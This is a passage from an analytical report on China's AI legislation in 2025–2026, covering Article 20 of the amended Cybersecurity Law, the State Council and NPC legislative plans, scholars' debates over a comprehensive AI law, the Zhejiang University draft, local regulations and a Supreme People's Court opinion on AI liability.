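Caixin Global presented the amendment as part of a "strategic shift" from a single, comprehensive AI law, which had stalled, to more flexible regulation by sector. On this view, the amendment was a substitute for that law. Caixin's English text is an AI-generated version of its Chinese reporting, so the exact phrase may be unreliable, but the argument is clear. The State Council had included an AI law in its legislative plan for two years and then dropped it, and five months later the legislature added an AI article to an existing law. Werner's update reached the same conclusion and called the result China's "first de facto AI regulatory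 regime".

The sequence fits the advice that Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission gave in July 2024, which was to amend existing laws before attempting a general one. But the amendment's history weakens the idea that officials planned it as a replacement. They started revising the law in 2022 for other reasons and added AI only after the first review. Werner's version of this idea is weaker still because it depends on provisions that the amendment does not contain.

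Yan Luo noted in a post on Inside Privacy (2025), a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, that Article 20 had no detailed policies or means of implementation. Luo still thought more specific regulations or technical standards were likely to follow, because the Cybersecurity Law is a high-level law on which other rules build.

Regulators already had a legal basis for AI rules, since they had based earlier ones on the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 gives them a more direct provision to cite, which may help when a rule concerns the safety of a model and has little to do with network security. Its call to "strengthen … safety supervision" may not be a sufficient basis for new duties on companies, since the article names no regulator and creates no power. A ministry that relied on it alone could also impose only the weak penalties that departmental rules can create.

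According to Caixin Global's summary, Zhang Yanlai, director of the Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, said the article gave future AI safety rules a legal basis. Zhang also thought that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical while a comprehensive law was not ready. The two points are compatible because a temporary clause can support rules that remain in force after a comprehensive law is passed.

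The science ministry's framework draft supports Zhang's second point, since it shows that an AI law existed in some form but was far from a finished bill. Article 20 is an odd stopgap, though, because it does not do what an AI law would do in the meantime. In January 2026, companies still had no AI-specific duties under the Cybersecurity Law. The article mainly gave AI a place in national legislation while the harder questions remained unresolved.

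The three readings lead to different expectations for 2026. If Article 20 was a substitute, an AI law should stay off both annual plans, the framework draft should go no further, and lawmakers should add AI clauses to other laws as they revise them. If it was a stopgap, the AI law should return to the plans, preferably with a named drafting body or a place among the bills for first review. If it was a foundation, regulators should issue new rules or standards that cite Article 20 as their basis.

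Regulators would need new rules of that kind with or without a dedicated law, so the rules would not show whether one was still coming. The legislative plans are a better test. Leaving an AI law out of a single year's plan would prove little, since the Personal Information Protection Law took well over a decade. But if an AI law returned to the agenda within months of the amendment, it would be much harder to argue that the amendment was a substitute for one.

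## 2026: comprehensive AI legislation returns to the agenda

On 11 May 2026, just over six months after the legislature passed the amendment, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but it did not name a bill. A planning official repeated the promise in November. By the end of that month, the government had not published a draft or a timetable.

### March 2026: still a research subject

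The year's first official statements came at the annual NPC session. On 9 March Zhao Leji, chairman of the Standing Committee, presented the *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026). Zhao named more than twenty laws the Committee would pass or revise that year, and added that it would "strengthen research on legislation in artificial intelligence and other sectors". The Committee had made much the same promise in March 2025.

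Zhao also said the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law strengthened legal accountability and improved the protection of data and personal information. This summary does not mention Article 20. If lawmakers had meant Article 20 to serve in place of an AI law, the report would have been a natural place to mention it, but the summary is only one sentence long, so the omission proves little.

Justice Minister He Rong, whose ministry reviews the State Council's bills, sounded more urgent. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) quotes the minister as pledging to "accelerate research and legislation" on AI. The Chinese wording in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) is a smaller commitment, to speed up research on legislation (加快研究……立法).

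The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, called in its report for progress on AI-related legislation and a faster start on a system to prevent and control AI safety risks. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better laws and ethics guidelines on AI and for strengthening the existing tools of algorithm registration and security assessment.

The newsletter aisafetychina concluded from this that a comprehensive AI law was not imminent, and that lawmakers would more likely keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had with the Cybersecurity Law. It expected the detailed legislative plans to be a better guide.

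### The two plans of 11 May

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee published their plans on the same day. *Legal Daily*'s *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

The State Council promised to improve AI governance and to "speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). It also promised faster legislation on AI's foundations, such as data, computing power, algorithms and secure supply chains, and on important applications. Since the Council listed these narrower laws separately, "comprehensive legislation" most likely means a general statute. The *Legal Daily* reporter used nearly the same term for a national AI law. Still, the Council avoided that title, and the phrase could describe a group of laws.

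The full translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows that the promise appears in the plan's preface, before the list of projects. The list has 14 bills for submission to the Standing Committee, each with a drafting body, and none of them is an AI law. The 28 bills that the Council was preparing to submit include the Telecommunications Law and a law on cybercrime, but no AI law. None of the 24 State Council regulations scheduled for the year is specifically about AI either.

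An AI bill could still reach the legislature under the plan's last section. That section allows unlisted projects if they are urgently needed to develop "new productive forces", a slogan officials often attach to AI, or if the Party leadership or the State Council assigns them.

The Standing Committee's position had not changed since 2024. It kept the healthy development of AI among the preparatory items, to be reviewed only "depending on circumstances". Neither body said who would draft the law, work the science ministry had been leading at the end of 2024. The official English summary of both plans, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), does not mention AI.

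The State Council listed a "draft artificial intelligence law" among its preparatory bills in 2023 and 2024, but the bill did not reach the legislature in those two years. The 2026 promise is worded more urgently but is a weaker formal commitment, because the promised law has no title and is not on the list.

In 2025, the Council promised only to "advance legislative work" on AI. In 2026 it added "speed up" and "comprehensive", returning to an aim it had appeared to drop a year before. This is only a statement of intent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Article 20 had replaced an AI law.

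### From July to November: a firmer promise, no bill

At a press conference on 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman Jiang Yi discussed AI policy. The technology site IT Home headlined its report *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), or "NDRC: will speed up the legislative process for the AI Law". The remarks in the article cover monitoring risks, preparing for emergencies, keeping AI under human direction and dealing with its effects on employment. None of them mention a law, so the headline is weak evidence that the agency had a bill by that name in mind.

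A more authoritative statement followed on 23 October, when the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body in charge of internet policy, issued a plan for the country's digital development up to 2030. According to the *Beijing News* report *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026), the plan calls for progress on "foundational legislation" (基础性立法) in AI, the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online abuse. For driverless vehicles and low-flying aircraft, the commission asked only for more research on legislation.

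Zhao's March report had placed AI in the research category. AI is now grouped with laws that include the long-delayed Telecommunications Law, so the change is not entirely encouraging.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, combined the terms used in May and October. Wang said the government would sum up China's experience in governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法) to build the "four beams and eight pillars" (a Chinese expression for the main structure of a house) of the AI legal system. The rest of the statement, on faster legislation for data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, closely followed the State Council's plan. Caixin, which reported the remarks, gave no date or drafting body for the law and noted that China still had no national statute specifically on AI.

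Three days later the NPC Standing Committee ended a session in which its leaders discussed several draft laws but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. This international agreement was the session's only AI item.

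Zhao had announced the corruption law passed at that session in March. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) records its first reading on 25 August, so it passed less than eleven weeks after reaching the legislature. The Standing Committee can act quickly once a draft is finished and the leadership wants the law. The delay to the AI law probably comes from the drafting and the disagreements it would have to settle.

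### Must a general law wait?

Scholars were still divided on whether China knew enough about AI to write a general law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, told *Legal Daily* in July that China should keep making separate rules for now and pass a unified law later. Zhi argued that such rules had already dealt with problems in algorithms, generative AI and facial recognition, and that AI's uses differ so much across industries that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. In the meantime, court cases, local regulations and pilot schemes would give the eventual drafters something to work from.

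Zhi's conditions for a unified law were that lawmakers understand how AI itself develops, how industries use it in practice, and how the existing rules and their enforcement work. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi offered no way to tell when lawmakers know enough. Because the technology changes every few months, anyone who wants to delay can always say that lawmakers don't yet understand how it develops.

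Zhi was more positive about Article 20 than most commentators. Zhi said the AI provisions in the amended Cybersecurity Law had given a "solid legal basis" (坚实的法律依据) to the healthy development of AI and to trustworthy, reliable and controllable technology.

Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years suggest a more modest view. They include rules on training data and data ownership, and a clear division of liability among developers, providers and users. Zhi also wanted to move the requirements on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation, to give them more authority. Article 20 does none of this. English readers may miss the point, because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) leaves out the remark on the Cybersecurity Law and the three conditions. It also merges Zhi's answers with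 the other interviewee's.

That interviewee, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, wanted legislation to focus on an overall framework with two layers. The first would direct everyone in the industry towards certain social values and rights, and the second would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

Such a law could come earlier than the one Zhi had in mind, since lawmakers can divide authority among regulators without first settling how to test a model. It would also partly address Zhi's worry about empty principles, because companies care a great deal about which agency can stop their products. But dividing authority is politically difficult, and the scholars' earlier drafts disagreed on whether AI needed a new regulator.

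Wang Yi, also of the CASS Institute of Law, made a more theoretical case for a dedicated law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang argues that legislators have become stuck trying to balance efficiency, safety and innovation, and that China's AI rules, scattered over many fields without a common purpose, leave gaps and overlap. Wang proposes a single AI law whose purpose is to build trust, with provisions to make algorithms, data, companies and regulators trustworthy.

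The complaint about gaps and overlaps is a good reason for a general law. Trust is less useful for making hard choices. A year of testing may make people trust a medical system more, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether the extra safety justified the delay.

In its May plan, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation and the narrower laws at the same time, rather than in Zhi's sequence.

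### The Zhejiang University draft

Scholars at Zhejiang University published the newest unofficial draft of an AI law on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles in eight chapters, down from 174 articles in the first version. Red Star News reports in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that the team worked on it for nearly half a year, visited more than 20 companies in Hangzhou and exchanged views with ministries.

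The draft's main idea is "fit" (适配). Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the university's institute for digital law, argued that the danger in AI comes less from powerful machines than from a mismatch between a system and its task. The draft therefore grades three things separately:

- what the system can do, on four levels from assisting with a task to acting autonomously;
- how reliable its judgement is, on four levels, taking in accuracy, the ability to recognise abnormal inputs, and whether a person can take over;
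- how much the task matters, on three levels, taking in how severe and how reversible the harm could be and how many people it could affect.

The negative list and the "critical AI" category in the earlier drafts classified products or systems, whereas under the Zhejiang draft the same system could be acceptable for one job and unacceptable for another. Sun gave the example of medicine, where AI can quickly review large numbers of scans and pathology samples but is limited in its reasoning on rare and difficult diseases. A hospital that left those cases entirely to the system would create a mismatch between the system's abilities and its task. If a system performs badly, its owner could move it to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

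The draft presumes that a task has a high impact if it concerns health, personal liberty, education, employment, policing or the courts, among other areas. It also bans some applications regardless of their impact.

Companies had complained of duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. Scholars told Caixin (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, 2026) that the draft responds to all three complaints while protecting users' rights.

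The principle of fit could help with these complaints, since a small firm with a simple tool for a minor task should face few duties. But it could also make them worse, because the three scales allow 48 combinations and the draft requires an assessment for a particular version, use and setting, then a new one when the system or the task changes. A company that sells one model to hospitals, schools and banks might have to carry out several assessments and repeat them after each major update. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test a system's judgement, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the result would affect liability in court.

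### Local regulations as trials

The Zhejiang team developed its draft alongside research for two local regulations in Hangzhou, one of them on the AI industry. Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed the first local AI industry regulations in 2022, and many other places were writing their own. By October 2026, as the state magazine *Outlook* reported in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), the local legislatures of Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun to review drafts. Guangzhou was about to review its draft for the third time, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had put theirs out for public comment.

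These drafts mostly aim to promote the industry, but they go further on regulation than those of 2022. Jiangsu's draft covers algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care, finance and justice. If a decision may affect a person's rights, the provider would have to explain it in understandable terms when that person asks. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would let companies test new products within set limits while the risks are still uncertain.

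Hangzhou's draft has China's first separate chapter on open-source AI, as the newspaper *Meiri Shangbao* reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026). The draft would protect some providers of open-source data from liability and cautiously widen the use of copyrighted works for training. It also aims to stop companies from using AI as a pretext for unfair dismissals.

Zhang Linghan, one of the professors behind the Scholars' Draft, told *Outlook* that the local rules were a way of exploring how to legislate on AI nationally. Few of them had passed by October, so most have no results yet. Shenzhen's older regulation requires the city to publish lists of possible uses for AI. When the city's legislature checked how this worked, it found that officials had put more effort into publishing the lists than into getting anyone to use the technology.

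A city like Hangzhou has little room to settle who is liable for harm from AI or who owns its output, because only national legislation can set the basic rules of civil law. For this reason, the experts and local officials in the *Outlook* article wanted national rules on liability, citizens' rights and the ownership of training data.

### New rules without an AI law, and the use of Article 20

The Supreme People's Court addressed AI liability before the legislature did, issuing an opinion on 7 September that covers deepfakes, false statements by chatbots, driver assistance and model training. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained it in CCTV News' *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”* (2026). Anyone who makes a digital double of a real person needs that person's permission. If a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller each pay according to their share of the responsibility,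 or equally if a court cannot determine the shares. Companies that are not at fault do not pay, and the opinion shields free open-source AI, much as the scholars' drafts had proposed.

Shen traced two of these rules, on injunctions and shared liability, to the 2020 Civil Code. The court could therefore narrow the gap in civil liability by applying existing law to new facts, without an AI law. In 2024, Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission had recommended this as the first step.

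Lawmakers also continued to put AI rules into other laws. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that the Standing Committee reviewed in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua. On 26 November the National Data Administration asked for public comment on twelve measures on data for AI. The measures would apply property rights in data to AI training, encourage developers to pay for data, and clarify who is liable when data is transferred, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). These steps are equally consistent with regulating AI without a general law and with the State Council's May plan, which called for such rules in addition to comprehensive legislation.

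There is little sign so far that Article 20 has been used much as a basis for other AI rules. It calls on the state to promote training data resources, and the National Data Administration's measures would do so, but Xinhua's report does not connect the two. *Outlook* does not mention Article 20 when it places the local regulations within the framework of the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and departmental rules, such as new ones on AI services that imitate human interaction. Zhi called the amended law a solid basis but gave no example of a rule that rests on it.

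A new AI rule would be better evidence that the amendment had made a difference if it named Article 20, or if it imposed safety duties on a model's developer where no network service is involved and the older articles would not apply. A rule that cites the Cybersecurity Law as a whole would not show this, since earlier AI rules also cited it.
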